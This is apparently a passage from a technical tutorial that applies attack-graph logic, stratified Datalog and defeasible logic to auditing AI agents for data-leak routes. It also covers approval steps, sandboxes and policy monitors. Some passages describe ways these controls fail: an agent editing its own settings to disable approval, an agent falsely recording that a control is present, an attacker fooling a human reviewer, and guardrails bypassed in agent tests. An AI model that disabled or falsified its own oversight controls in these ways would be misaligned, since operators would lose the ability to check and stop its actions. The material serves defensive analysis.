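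Saha kept MulVAL and added stratified negation throughout its rules, partly to model the access policies of Windows XP and SELinux. But a logical attack graph records only the rules that succeed, so if an attack depends on "not p", the graph can show that p is false but not why.

One of Saha's examples is an attack that needs a running service. A buffer overflow, in which an attacker sends a program more data than it has room for, typically crashes the service. Suppose the other attack consists of changing files through that service:

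```
can_reach, overflow_bug             →  crashed
can_reach, open_share, not crashed  →  files_changed
```

If the attacker can reach the service, the shared folder is open and there is no overflow bug, then `files_changed` follows. MulVAL's graph would only list "not crashed" as one of the reasons. Saha's graph also shows that `crashed` fails because the only rule for it needs `overflow_bug`, which is absent.

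We can explain why something happened by pointing to one rule that fired, but to explain why something did not happen, we have to find a failed condition in every rule that could have produced it. Saha therefore changed the Datalog engine to record failed attempts as well as successful ones.

The extra detail can change what an administrator does. Windows controls access by checking a list of "allow" and "deny" entries. It may fail to deny access either because the list has no "deny" entry or because an "allow" entry comes before it, and only Saha's graph shows which of these happened. For an AI agent, a similar explanation of a "safe" verdict would show that `approval` blocks the leak by message and `sandbox` the leak by code, so the operator would know what each control is for.

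Saha also made it faster to test changes to the network. With negation, adding a fact can remove conclusions, so the algorithm tracks possible additions and removals together. Updating the analysis after adding one machine to a network of 200 took between 9% and 60% of the time needed to redo it from scratch, depending on how the machines were connected. Updating it after removing one took less than 1%.

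### When "not" gives the wrong answer

Suppose the service has an overflow bug. The rule for `crashed` fires and the rule for `files_changed` does not, so the model classifies the files as safe. The extra bug makes the network look more secure, but the attacker can actually change the files without crashing the service.

Ou described this mistake in 2005, using the example of an attacker who plants a malicious program on a server and could also crash it. In such a model, "not crashed" means that the attacker has no way to cause a crash, but the attack requires only that the attacker does not have to cause one. Ou recommends deleting the condition, on the assumption that the attacker will leave the service running. Deleting it may cause a false alarm if the attack is possible only after a crash, but the model will still find the ordinary attack.

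Negation works for privilege separation, because the defender decides whether to use it, but not for a crash, because the attacker decides whether to cause one. The same distinction applies to agents. For example, a mail system might lock any account that sends more than 100 messages an hour. If the leak rule had the condition "not locked", every agent able to send 101 messages in an hour would count as safe, although one message is enough to leak a password.

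### Countermeasures that can be countered

Bruce Schneier's attack trees divide an attacker's goal into smaller steps. Some goals require all of their steps, and others require any one of them. Kordy, Mauw, Radomirović and Schweitzer added defences in 2010. In their attack–defence trees, a countermeasure can cancel an attack node, and a further attack can cancel the countermeasure. Here is the leak by message as such a tree, with an attacker who may be able to deceive the person approving messages:

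```
leak_by_message             (attack: needs all three capabilities)
├─ read_private
├─ read_untrusted
├─ send
└─ cancelled by approval    (defence)
   └─ cancelled by fool_reviewer    (attack)
```

The tree corresponds to a logical formula:

`leak_by_message = read_private and read_untrusted and send and not (approval and not fool_reviewer)`

We can evaluate it from the bottom up in a single pass. If the agent has all three capabilities and the operator has installed `approval`, the leak is possible only if the attacker can fool the reviewer.

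Although the tree contains "not", each side's actions can only help that side, because the attacker's actions lie beneath an even number of cancellations and the defender's beneath an odd number. Once we fix the defences, the result is therefore monotone in the attacker's actions, and the quick test for minimal unsafe sets works again. The minimal set consists of the three capabilities, plus `fool_reviewer` if `approval` is present.

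Because of this division, a tree cannot represent a crash that ruins the attacker's own plan, or two automatic reviewers that each rely on the other to do the checking. A monitor that an attacker could use to leak data would need two entries, one as a defence and one as an attack.

A tree also cannot contain the cycles that often occur in MulVAL's rules. For example, an attacker with full control of a machine can change its files, and one who can change its files may be able to plant a program and gain full control. Choosing which countermeasures to install is a separate search problem, and answer set programming is well suited to it.

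### How accurate were the predictions?

Sommestad and Sandström compared MulVAL's predictions with real attacks in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool* (2015). They built networks for eight fictitious organisations and monitored 199 machines. Scripts imitated office workers who opened every attachment and clicked every link. Two teams of Swedish defence specialists attacked the networks for 48 hours with publicly available tools and gained full control of 40 machines.

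| MulVAL's prediction | Attackers gained full control | Attackers did not | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| possible | 6 | 74 | 8% |
| impossible | 34 | 85 | 29% |

The attackers were more than three times as likely to succeed where MulVAL had predicted they could not. The 74 machines in the first row are weak evidence against the tool, because a route may exist even if two teams do not find it in two days. MulVAL was clearly wrong about the 34 machines in the second row.

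All 34 errors involved vulnerabilities that the scanner, Nexpose, had missed, but adding those vulnerabilities by hand corrected only seven of the predictions. For the other 27 machines, MulVAL modeled a remote attack as giving the attacker an ordinary user's privileges, when it actually gave full control. With both problems fixed, MulVAL predicted all 40 successful attacks.

Sommestad and Sandström also tried counting any level of access as a success, with the missing vulnerabilities added. This caught all 40 machines too, but flagged the vast majority of the others.

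The test covered one tool and one scanner, on networks with unusually outdated software. Still, it shows that monotone reasoning is conservative only relative to its input facts and rules.

### Attacks that remove things

*SPEAR* (Podder, Caglar and colleagues, 2025) drops the monotonicity assumption. In its Attack-Connectivity Graph, each attack has preconditions, facts it makes true and facts it makes false. A crash can therefore make `running` false, and an alarm can close a connection that the attacker was using.

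This handles the crashed service correctly. Suppose an attacker can change the files only while the service is running, and nobody restarts it after a crash. The table compares an attacker who can change the files straight away with one who first needs a password that only the crash exposes.

| Model | Can change files straight away | Needs the crash first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | possible | impossible |
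| Monotone, condition deleted | possible | possible |
| With "not crashed" | impossible | impossible |
| Attacks can remove facts | possible | impossible |

The more accurate model is harder to analyze. Podder and colleagues prove that deciding whether an attack path exists is PSPACE-complete, even for a single machine. The problem can be solved in polynomial time when no step removes a fact. Because the full graph would be exponentially large, they describe it compactly and search it with AI planners, which are programs that look for a sequence of actions leading to a goal.

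Their tool also suggests ways to secure the network. It looks for changes that block every attack path, or make the shortest one longer, while leaving at least one legitimate connection to each service that needs one. An operator could use a similar requirement to reject a fix that stops an email assistant from sending any replies. The tool considers only changes that remove something from the model, such as an initial fact or an effect of an attack, to keep the search manageable. It therefore still represents a new defence by deleting what the defence prevents, even though the attacks are no longer monotone.

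### Guardrails on a graph of an agent

*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a graph of this general kind to AI agents. Its Audit Knowledge Graph has a node for each important component, such as a tool, a memory operation or the interface to the language model. Edges show which components call one another, pass data or control what runs next. The graph also records known or suspected weaknesses in each component.

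Each built-in guardrail has its own entry, which lists the protected component, the defence mechanism and the rule it enforces. In the running example, an entry could attach a human approval step to `send`, with the rule that a person must agree to every outgoing message. The route from a stranger's email to `send` remains, but the guardrail becomes a constraint that an attack along this route has to satisfy or bypass.

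AgentLens then tests candidate routes by running the agent with its guardrails switched on. It derived an average of 14 routes per agent across five open-source coding agents and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, about 63 per 100 routes. A confirmed vulnerability shows that the guardrails on a route were not enough, while an unsuccessful test is weaker evidence that they were, because a different input might still get through.

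## How far does a rule that says "unless the control is present" go?

Ou represented privilege separation by adding a "not" to the rule for the attack, and the same repair works for agents. In the running example, rules 1 and 2 each get one more condition:

```
1.  read_private, read_untrusted, send, not approval     →  leak_by_message
2.  read_private, read_untrusted, run_code, not sandbox  →  leak_by_code
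3.  leak_by_message                                      →  leak
4.  leak_by_code                                         →  leak
```

No rule produces `approval` or `sandbox`, so the program can check both conditions against the starting set before it fires any rule. Rule 1 never fires if the operator has installed the approval step, and rule 2 never fires if the operator has installed the sandbox.

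### Listing what the agent lacks

We can even get rid of the "not". Before the analysis starts, a short program goes through the controls that the rules mention and adds an element for each one the agent lacks. An agent without an approval step gets `no_approval`, and an agent without a sandbox gets `no_sandbox`. The first two rules then ask for these elements:

```
1.  read_private, read_untrusted, send, no_approval     →  leak_by_message
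2.  read_private, read_untrusted, run_code, no_sandbox  →  leak_by_code
```

These are ordinary if-then rules again, so the counter algorithm works without change. The model now has nine elements, four rules and at most four preconditions per rule, which raises the bound from 19 steps to 25. The algorithm takes 19 steps for an agent with all four capabilities and neither control. The table shows the verdicts for an agent with all four capabilities.

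| `approval` | `sandbox` | Elements added | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| installed | installed | none | safe |
| installed | missing | `no_sandbox` | unsafe: leak by code |
| missing | installed | `no_approval` | unsafe: leak by message |
| missing | missing | both | unsafe: both routes |

Safety is monotone again, provided that we count a missing control as something the agent has. Gaining a capability or losing a control can only enlarge the closure. Leaving aside the outcomes themselves, there are two minimal unsafe sets:

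- `read_private`, `read_untrusted`, `send`, `no_approval`
- `read_private`, `read_untrusted`, `run_code`, `no_sandbox`

Each set now specifies the control that must be absent, so the list is enough for an exact test. The quick check for minimality also works and takes five closures per set.

Pooling agents becomes safer too. Earlier, an assistant with an approval step and a mailer without one passed as safe together, because the pool contained `approval`. Now each agent also contributes what it lacks. The mailer contributes `no_approval`, so rule 1 classifies the pool as unsafe. This can be too cautious, because a program that only reads a calendar has no approval step either, and pooling it with a well-guarded assistant would trigger the same rule. The operator can avoid this by adding `no_approval` only for agents that can send messages.

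The convenient properties depend on every rule that mentions a control requiring that control to be absent. The two automatic reviewers that relied on each other break this condition. Installing the first adds `reviewer_a` and removes `no_reviewer_a`, which may open one route while closing another, so the quick minimality check can fail.

Once rules can mention both an element and its absence, they can express any yes-or-no question about the starting set, although some questions need a very long list of rules. Two rules are enough to test whether an even number of the elements a and b is present: "a, b → even" and "no_a, no_b → even". Spera used evenness to show what the monotone model cannot express.

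### When a control depends on something else

An installed approval step may not be working. Suppose the agent has a bypass mode that lets it act without asking anyone. We add two rules and change the last condition of rule 1:

```
5.  bypass_mode                      →  approval_disabled
6.  approval, not approval_disabled  →  approval_active
1.  read_private, read_untrusted, send, not approval_active  →  leak_by_message
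```

The starting set alone no longer shows whether rule 1 fires, because rule 6 may still derive `approval_active`. A program that tried rule 1 first would report a leak, then derive `approval_active`, and be unable to retract that result. A program therefore has to finish rule 5 before rule 6, and rule 6 before rule 1.

Apt, Blair and Walker, in *Towards a Theory of Declarative Knowledge* (1988), worked out when such an order exists. Their principle is to put "not" only in front of something whose meaning is already fixed. They call a set of rules stratified if we can divide it into layers that meet two conditions:

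- If a rule requires an element to be present, all the rules that produce the element are in the same layer or a lower one.
- If a rule requires an element to be absent, all the rules that produce the element are in a lower layer.

To test whether the rules are stratified, we build a dependency graph. We draw an arrow from each element to every element mentioned in a rule that produces it, and mark the arrow as negative if the mention comes after a "not". Apt and colleagues prove that the rules are stratified exactly when no cycle contains a negative arrow. A program can check this by grouping all elements that lead to one another and looking for a negative arrow inside a group. In the example, the longest chain runs from `leak` through `leak_by_message`, `approval_active` and `approval_disabled` to `bypass_mode`. It contains two negative arrows but never returns to where it started, so the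 rules are stratified.

Cycles without a negative arrow do no harm. For example, an agent that can edit files may be able to install a program, and an installed program may let it edit more files. But one more reasonable-looking rule about the approval step would fail the test:

```
edit_settings, not approval_active  →  approval_disabled
```

An agent that can edit its own settings can switch off the approval step, unless a person must approve that change too. `approval_active` and `approval_disabled` then each depend on the other's absence, so the rules can't be evaluated layer by layer and need the stable models of answer set programming.

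Without that rule, three layers are enough. Here is the result for an agent with all four capabilities, an approval step and a sandbox.

| Layer | Rules | Reached with bypass mode off | Reached with bypass mode on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | nothing | `approval_disabled` |
| 2 | 6 | `approval_active` | nothing |
| 3 | 1 to 4 | nothing | `leak_by_message`, `leak` |

There is often more than one way to choose the layers. Rule 2 could move down to the first layer, because it depends only on the starting set. Apt and colleagues prove that the choice never changes the result, so two auditors who divide the same rules differently will still reach the same conclusions.

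They also prove that every conclusion has support, meaning that it is either a given fact or the result of a rule whose conditions all hold. When bypass mode is off, rule 6 does not constrain whether approval is disabled, so ordinary logic would allow approval to be disabled for no reason. Layered evaluation does not conclude `approval_disabled` in this case, because no rule that could produce it fires.

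The layers that Spera adds above the closure are also stratified. One finds the rules that are missing exactly one precondition. For each precondition, a helper rule records that all the others are present, and a "not" checks that this one is missing. Spera uses these results to suggest capabilities an agent could safely acquire next, discarding any that would lead to a forbidden outcome.

If we list missing controls as elements, the discarded answers are also useful. For an agent with all four capabilities and both controls, rule 1 lacks only `no_approval` and rule 2 lacks only `no_sandbox`, so the operator learns that each route is one failed control away from a leak. If the agent also lacked `send`, rule 1 would be two conditions short.

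### What the layers cost

Layered evaluation needs only a small change to the counter algorithm. Each counter starts at the rule's total number of conditions, including those with "not". When the program finishes a layer, it takes each element that the layer could have produced but did not, and lowers the counter of every rule that requires that element to be absent. It does the same for elements that are missing from the starting set and that no rule produces. If an element is present, the counters of rules that require its absence never reach zero.

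The running time is still O(n + mk), for the same reasons as before. Finding the layers takes no longer, because the dependency graph has at most mk arrows and a standard algorithm finds the groups in one pass. With 12 elements, six rules and at most four conditions per rule, the evaluation takes at most 36 steps.

Rules with variables take more computation. A rule about three agents at a time has up to N³ cases when there are N agents. Apt and colleagues show that the computation always ends if the rules cannot build new objects out of old ones. The polynomial bound is a standard result in database theory. Chomicki (2008), in *Data Integration*, states it for stratified Datalog in terms of data complexity, which measures how computation grows with the number of facts while the rules stay fixed. The power of N depends on the number of variables in a rule, so a modeller who writes a rule with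 ten variables may wait a long time despite the polynomial bound.

In practice this kind of evaluation can be fast enough to run before every action. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, a monitor that checks an agent's actions against rules in Datalog with stratified negation. For example, one rule blocks a protected call if there is no record of an approval:

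```
Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", so the conclusion is on the left. On τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond, and the median task running time rose by less than 7%. In a test of policies that track where information flows, running times rose by 35% to 104%, partly because the language model took additional turns after the monitor had blocked something.

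### What happens when a fact is missing

The two "not"s in the approval rules have opposite effects when information is missing. If nobody has recorded that the agent has an approval step, the program cannot derive `approval_active`, so it reports a leak that may not be possible. The operator then investigates and corrects the record. If somebody has turned on bypass mode without recording it, the program cannot derive `approval_disabled`, so it treats the approval step as active. It then misses a real leak, and nobody has a reason to investigate because the verdict is "safe".

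The number of "not"s on the path from the forbidden outcome down to a fact determines which kind of mistake omitting that fact can cause, because each "not" reverses the effect of the omission. If the number is odd, omitting the fact can only cause a false alarm. If it is even, including zero, omitting the fact can hide a leak.

| Fact | "Not"s on the way from `leak` | If nobody records it | If somebody records it wrongly |
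|---|---|---|---|
| `send` | 0 | possible missed leak | possible false alarm |
| `approval` | 1 | possible false alarm | possible missed leak |
| `bypass_mode` | 2 | possible missed leak | possible false alarm |

Capabilities have a count of zero, so forgetting one is dangerous even though no "not" is involved. The same is true of the vulnerabilities missing from MulVAL's input in the Swedish test. Facts with a count of two are easier to overlook because they look like minor details about a control.

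The counting rule also reveals a problem with the simple encoding that uses `no_approval`, which has a count of zero in the rewritten rules. If a person has to enter `no_approval` by hand and forgets, the model includes an approval step that the agent does not have. The encoding is cautious only if a program adds `no_approval` whenever `approval` is absent.

Some facts lie behind both odd and even numbers of "not"s. In Saha's model of Windows, a policy violation occurs when somebody can access data and the policy does not allow it. The policy allows access if the list contains an "allow" entry and no "deny" entry that blocks it. A "deny" entry therefore lies behind two "not"s, and leaving it out of the input can make a violation look like permitted access.

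But another rule lets an attacker take over a machine if the policy allows them to change a program that the administrator runs. On that path, the same "deny" entry is under only one "not", so leaving it out can make an impossible attack look possible. An operator has to record such facts exactly, because neither adding extra ones nor leaving some out is a cautious default.

The repair for `bypass_mode` is to require evidence that the control is working, instead of relying on the absence of evidence that it is not:

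```
6.  approval, approval_confirmed  →  approval_active
```

A deployment script could have the agent try to send a test message, and record `approval_confirmed` only if the message is held for a person's approval. If nobody runs the script, the approval step doesn't count. Every fact about the control is now negated exactly once. The operator can keep "not approval_disabled" as a third condition in rule 6, which can only make the rule harder to satisfy.

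FORGE's rule for protected calls already has this form, since it blocks the call unless an approval is on record. Palumbo and colleagues also show how one rule can mix the two directions. In their policy for an airline's customer-service agent, a rule blocks a cancellation when the customer gives their own mistake as the reason, the agent has looked up the reservation, and nothing shows that the airline allows the cancellation. If the monitor has no record that the cancellation is allowed, it blocks the request, which is cautious. But if it fails to recognise the customer's reason, this rule doesn't fire, and another rule has to stop the cancellation.

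Requiring positive evidence of a control protects against facts that someone forgot to record, but not against false ones. If `approval_confirmed` comes from a file that the agent can edit, the agent can falsely record that the control is present. Palumbo and colleagues address this by keeping the monitor outside the agent, assuming that nobody can tamper with it, and excluding policies that would let an agent change the policy. A confirmation can also go out of date when somebody changes the control during a run.

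Nor does counting "not"s catch the earlier mistake with the crashed service, where no fact was missing.

Caution can also reduce how many legitimate tasks an agent completes. FORGE records every earlier event that might have influenced an action. It errs on the side of recording too many connections rather than missing one, which can block harmless actions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks hidden in the text an agent reads, adding FORGE's policy to a defence that uses only prompting cut the share of successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. But the share of tasks completed without any attack also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. The results do not show how much of this loss came from unnecessary connections and how much from the policy itself.

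### Updating the verdict after a change

In the encoding that lists missing controls, removing a control adds an element. The program can therefore put `no_approval` on the to-do list and continue from the old closure, finding any new leak without starting over.

Installing a control deletes an element, which is harder because earlier conclusions may depend on it. A standard database method called delete-and-rederive first removes everything that might depend on the deleted element, then restores whatever can still be derived without it. Suppose an agent has all four capabilities and no controls, and the operator installs the approval step. The method removes `leak_by_message` and `leak`, then restores `leak` because rule 4 still produces it.

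Spera bounds such an update at |Δ| × (n + mk) steps, where |Δ| is the number of affected conclusions. Starting again takes on the order of n + mk steps, so the bound guarantees no improvement for a single verdict. The method is more useful for Spera's list of capabilities that an agent could acquire next, because that list needs a separate closure for every candidate.

When the rules have several layers, Saha's updating algorithm swaps possible additions and removals at every "not". For example, turning on bypass mode may add `approval_disabled`, which may remove `approval_active`, which may add `leak_by_message` and `leak`. If another setting had already disabled the approval step, the algorithm would stop at `approval_disabled`, because a second reason for it doesn't change anything that depends on it.

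Layers also make early answers unreliable. In a monotone model, every conclusion is final as soon as it appears, so a program can report a leak while other facts are still arriving. If a rule uses "not", a fact that arrives later can overturn the report. FORGE therefore decides on an action only after its rule engine has received every earlier event that may have influenced that action.

### Proving that something is absent

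An auditor may want proof of a verdict. *Safety is Non-Compositional* defines a certificate for a conclusion as the starting set and the ordered list of rules that fired. The list has at most m rules, and the auditor can check a list of ℓ rules in about ℓ × k steps by firing them again.

With layers, a certificate for a leak also has to show that the control was not active. For the agent with bypass mode on, it goes like this:

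1. `bypass_mode` is in the starting set, so rule 5 produces `approval_disabled`.
2. Only rule 6 can produce `approval_active`, and `approval_disabled` blocks it. So `approval_active` is absent.
3. Rule 1 fires and produces `leak_by_message`.
4. Rule 3 fires and produces `leak`.

An auditor can check steps 1, 3 and 4 using only the starting set and the rules those steps mention. Checking step 2 requires the complete list of rules, because a single overlooked rule could produce `approval_active`.

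A proof that a control is absent can be circular and still be valid. Suppose two monitors each start only when the other is running, and nothing else starts either of them. Neither will ever run, and the absence of each correctly explains the absence of the other, but the same circular reasoning could not prove that they are running.

In the monotone model, only "safe" verdicts need a proof of absence, and a certificate for a leak remains valid whatever the operator adds later. With layers, a later addition can invalidate that certificate too, for example a second rule that produces `approval_active`.

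The encoding with missing controls keeps the short certificates. A proof of `leak` starts from `no_approval` as it would from any other fact, and the auditor only has to confirm that the configuration contains no approval step. Spera's method for combining certificates still works, although it has operations only for "either of these derivations is enough" and "all of these are necessary", and none for "not". For `leak`, it returns the two minimal unsafe sets, each with its missing control.

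## What does defeasible logic add?

With "not", every exception to a rule has to go inside that rule. To allow for a bypass mode that disables the approval step, we had to change the last condition of rule 1 and add two rules. Defeasible logic puts exceptions in separate rules and ranks the rules to settle conflicts. The philosopher Donald Nute developed it in the 1980s and 1990s, and Antoniou, Billington and colleagues later built a family of variants that handle conflicts differently (*A Flexible Framework for Defeasible Logics*, 2000).

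### Facts, rules and a ranking

Antoniou, Billington and colleagues (2001), in *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic*, list five ingredients:

- Facts are beyond dispute, for example that the agent has `send`.
- Strict rules, written with →, always hold. "An agent with the mail tool has `send`" could be one.
- Defeasible rules, written with ⇒, hold unless there is good enough evidence to the contrary.
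- Defeaters, written with ⇝, can block a conclusion but cannot establish the opposite one.
- A ranking, written with >, settles which of two rules wins if they have opposite conclusions.

The ranking affects only rules with opposite conclusions, so the rules do not need a single overall order. The ranking must not contain a cycle.

Here is the running example in this form. The symbol ¬ means "it is false that". It differs from the earlier "not", because "not leak" holds whenever `leak` cannot be derived, while `¬leak` holds only when a rule derives it.

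```
r1:  read_private, read_untrusted, send      ⇒  leak_by_message
r2:  read_private, read_untrusted, run_code  ⇒  leak_by_code
r3:  leak_by_message                         ⇒  leak
r4:  leak_by_code                            ⇒  leak
r5:  approval                                ⇒  ¬leak_by_message
r6:  sandbox                                 ⇒  ¬leak_by_code

r5 > r1,   r6 > r2
```

The first four rules are the same as in the monotone model, but with a different arrow. Each control adds one new rule and one line in the ranking.

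### What counts as a proof

The logic has two levels of proof. A definite proof of q, written +Δq, uses only facts and strict rules, and nothing can overturn it. A defeasible proof, written +∂q, can also use defeasible rules, but it must overcome any objections to q. −Δq means that q demonstrably has no definite proof, and −∂q means that it demonstrably has no defeasible proof.

There is a defeasible proof of q if there is a definite one, or if three conditions hold:

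1. Some strict or defeasible rule for q applies, meaning that all its conditions have defeasible proofs.
2. The logic has shown that the opposite of q, written ~q, has no definite proof.
3. Every rule for ~q fails, including defeaters. Either the logic has shown that one of the rule's conditions has no defeasible proof, or an applicable rule for q outranks it.

In symbols, A(r) is the set of conditions of rule r, R[q] is the set of all rules for q, and R_sd[q] is the same set without the defeaters:

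```
+∂q  if  (1)  +Δq
     or  (2)  (2.1)  ∃r ∈ R_sd[q]  ∀a ∈ A(r): +∂a,   and
              (2.2)  −Δ~q,                            and
              (2.3)  ∀s ∈ R[~q]:
                       (2.3.1)  ∃a ∈ A(s): −∂a,   or
                       (2.3.2)  ∃t ∈ R_sd[q]:  t > s  and  ∀a ∈ A(t): +∂a
```

The conditions for −∂q are the mirror image, with every "and" changed to "or" and every "some" to "all".

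Suppose an agent has all four capabilities and an approval step, but no sandbox. Rule r5 applies because `approval` is a fact. No fact or strict rule establishes `leak_by_message`, and r5 outranks the only opposing rule, r1, so `¬leak_by_message` is provable. Rule r2 also applies, and its only opponent, r6, does not apply because there is no sandbox, so `leak_by_code` is provable. Rule r4 then gives `leak`, so the verdict is "unsafe", which is correct.

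### Adding exceptions later

The bypass mode now takes one rule and one line in the ranking:

```
r7:  read_private, read_untrusted, send, bypass_mode  ⇒  leak_by_message
r7 > r5
```

r7 applies only when bypass mode is on. It then outranks r5, so the leak by message can be proved again. This requires no edits to r1 or r5, which is convenient when one team maintains the list of routes and another configures the controls for a particular deployment.

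The drawback is that an auditor can no longer tell from r1 alone when it takes effect. In the version with "not", rule 1 itself showed that approval matters. Here the auditor has to look up every rule with the opposite conclusion, then every rule that outranks one of those. An unrecorded `bypass_mode` can still hide a leak, as it could with "not".

The ranking and the defeaters add no expressive power to defeasible logic. Antoniou and colleagues prove that any theory with an acyclic ranking can be translated into an equivalent theory without either. The translation adds new elements that roughly mean "a stronger rule overrules this one" and serve much the same purpose as `approval_disabled` did earlier. The ranking and defeaters do make the rules easier to write and maintain.

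### Approval as a rule or as a defeater

An operator can also write the approval step as a defeater:

```
r5′:  approval  ⇝  ¬leak_by_message
```

Under the defeasible rule r5, an approval step is a good reason to conclude that messages will not leak private data. The defeater only blocks the conclusion that they will. An operator who has evidence that reviewers refuse messages that would leak private data can use r5, while the defeater suits one who knows only that somebody will look at the messages.

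Both versions block the proof of `leak_by_message`, and neither needs the ranking to do so, because any applicable opposing rule blocks a proof unless a stronger rule overrides it. The ranking r5 > r1 matters only for proving `¬leak_by_message`, which the defeater can never do. An operator who treats every unproved leak as absent will therefore get the same verdict from both versions, even though the second contains a much weaker claim.

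Defeaters are also useful for doubts about a control. Suppose somebody has recently changed the settings of the approval step, and nobody has checked whether it still works:

```
r8:  settings_changed  ⇝  leak_by_message
```

If r5 does not outrank r8, the proof of `¬leak_by_message` fails. `leak_by_message` can't be proved either, because r5 still opposes r1, and r8, as a defeater, cannot remove that opposition. The question stays open until somebody checks the settings.

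### When neither "leak" nor "no leak" has a proof

It is tempting to simplify the example by using the single conclusion `leak` for both routes:

```
m:  read_private, read_untrusted, send      ⇒  leak
c:  read_private, read_untrusted, run_code  ⇒  leak
a:  approval                                ⇒  ¬leak

a > m
```

The ranking is accurate because approval stops leaks by message but not leaks through code. For the agent with all four capabilities, an approval step and no sandbox, we can prove neither `leak` nor `¬leak`. Rules m and c support `leak`, but rule a opposes it and neither of them outranks a. Only a supports `¬leak`, and it outranks m but not c.

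An analyst who reads "leak not proved" as "safe" would pass this agent, although it can leak data through code. Without the approval step, the logic would have proved `leak`, so adding the step removed a correct warning, even though the step has nothing to do with code.

One repair is to give each route its own conclusion, as r1 to r6 do. Approval then opposes only `leak_by_message`, and `leak_by_code` can be proved. But this works only as long as every new route also gets its own conclusion. Suppose the agent gains a chat tool that approval does not cover, and somebody writes a rule from that tool to `leak_by_message`. Approval outranks r1 but not the new rule, so `leak_by_message` has no proof, and the same mistake is possible again.

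The other repair is to accept only a proof of `¬leak` as evidence of safety, and to send unresolved cases to a person. This requires a weak default rule, because a harmless agent with no controls would otherwise have no rule for `¬leak` at all. We also add the sandbox:

```
d:           ⇒  ¬leak        m > d,  c > d
s:  sandbox  ⇒  ¬leak        s > c
```

The table shows the results for an agent with all four capabilities.

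| Controls | What has a proof | If "leak not proved" means safe | If only a proof of `¬leak` means safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | `leak` | unsafe | unsafe |
| `approval` | neither | safe (wrong) | review |
| `sandbox` | neither | safe (wrong) | review |
| both | `¬leak` | safe | safe |

In the last row, approval outranks route m and the sandbox outranks route c, but neither outranks both. Together they are enough for a proof because the third condition lets a different rule outrank each opposing rule. Antoniou and colleagues call this team defeat. Some variants of the logic lack it and require a single rule to outrank every opposing rule. Under those variants, the agent with both controls would also go to review.

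### How far doubt should spread

An unresolved conflict can also affect conclusions further along. Suppose the settings of the approval step have changed, which suggests tampering, but the access log looks clean, which suggests there was none:

```
t1:  settings_changed  ⇒  tampered
t2:  log_clean         ⇒  ¬tampered
t3:  tampered          ⇒  ¬approval_works
t4:  approval          ⇒  approval_works
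```

No ranking settles the conflict between t1 and t2, so `tampered` is ambiguous. In standard defeasible logic, t3 then fails because `tampered` has no proof. Nothing else opposes t4, so `approval_works` can be proved despite the doubt about tampering. Researchers call this ambiguity blocking.

With ambiguity propagation, an opposing rule can block a proof even if the rule's conditions are only supported, not proved. Roughly, a conclusion is supported if a chain of rules leads to it and no stronger applicable rule beats any rule in the chain. Here t1 supports `tampered`, so t3 blocks t4, and `approval_works` has no proof.

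Antoniou and colleagues prove that everything provable with ambiguity propagation is also provable with ambiguity blocking, but not the reverse. They suggest that propagation may be preferable when a wrong conclusion has serious consequences. *Interdefinability of defeasible logic and logic programming under the well-founded semantics* (2011) also describes propagation as a more extreme form of scepticism.

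Propagation therefore suits a check that requires a proof of safety, because doubts about a control carry through to the verdict. It would worsen a check that passes an agent unless a leak is proved. Propagation leaves fewer conclusions with proofs, including conclusions that a leak exists, so that check would pass more unsafe agents.

A third way to repair the example with a single conclusion is to use support and call an agent safe only if `leak` has none. With approval alone, c supports `leak` and no stronger rule beats it, so the agent is unsafe. With both controls, a stronger rule beats each route and the agent is safe. This test gives the right result in all four rows of the table, and harmless agents pass without the default rule d.

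*Annotated Defeasible Logic* (2017) lets an operator use blocking for some conclusions and propagation for others in the same theory.

### What it costs

Maher (2001) proved in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* that a program can compute all the conclusions of a theory without variables in O(N) time, where N is the number of symbols in the theory, including the ranking. In most other logics that allow exceptions, deciding what follows from a theory is intractable even without variables.

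The algorithm first translates the theory into one without defeaters or a ranking, then works through a to-do list:

1. When it proves an element, it deletes that element from the conditions of every rule. A rule with no conditions left gives a tentative reason for its conclusion.
2. When it shows that an element has no proof, it deletes every rule that requires it. A conclusion with no rules left has no tentative reason.
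3. It accepts a conclusion if there is a tentative reason for it, none for the opposite, and no definite proof of the opposite.

The method deletes each condition and each rule at most once, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the theory. It closely resembles the counter algorithm for closures, but it keeps the remaining conditions instead of counting them. This takes more memory but leaves a simplified set of rules that an auditor can inspect.

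The translation makes the theory larger. The step that removes the ranking turns r1 to r6 and their two lines of ranking into 28 rules. Maher reports that the translations slowed the implementation by a large constant factor, although it ran very fast on theories that did not need them. Antoniou and colleagues report that another implementation, Deimos, can answer questions about theories with hundreds of thousands of defeasible rules.

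Variables increase the computational complexity, as they did for Datalog. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) presents a variant whose complexity is also linear without variables but exponential for arbitrary theories.

The standard logic is fast partly because it does not detect loops. Recall the two monitors that never run because each waits for the other. In defeasible logic, we might write:

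```
monitor_a  ⇒  monitor_b
monitor_b  ⇒  monitor_a
monitor_a  ⇒  ¬leak
```

The logic can prove neither that `monitor_a` holds nor that it has no proof. The third rule therefore remains a possible objection to `leak`. Unless a rule for `leak` outranks it, a monitor that never runs blocks the proof of a real leak. A check that accepts only proofs of `¬leak` avoids this mistake, because the third rule cannot prove `¬leak`. A variant of the logic detects such loops, and Maher expected it to take quadratic time.

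### What current systems do with a conflict

Research systems from 2026 handle unresolved conflicts between rules in several ways, one of which is to stop the agent. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) does this with a simulated robot arm, using Defeasible Deontic Logic, which adds obligations and permissions to defeasible logic. The arm pushed a cube across a grid of nine cells, and a rule prohibited the cube from entering the centre cell. Another rule permitted entry under a green sign and outranked the prohibition. Under a red sign, one rule required the cube to enter the centre and another required it to stay out, and neither outranked the other. A further rule covered this conflict and required the robot not to move.

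The planner discarded any action that it predicted would break the rules. In 400 runs, the robot kept the cube out of forbidden cells 64.7% of the time, 5.9 times as often as the same planner without rules. But it reached its goal in 66.2% of runs, down from 99.8% without the rules. The logic took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 12.5 seconds for planning each action.

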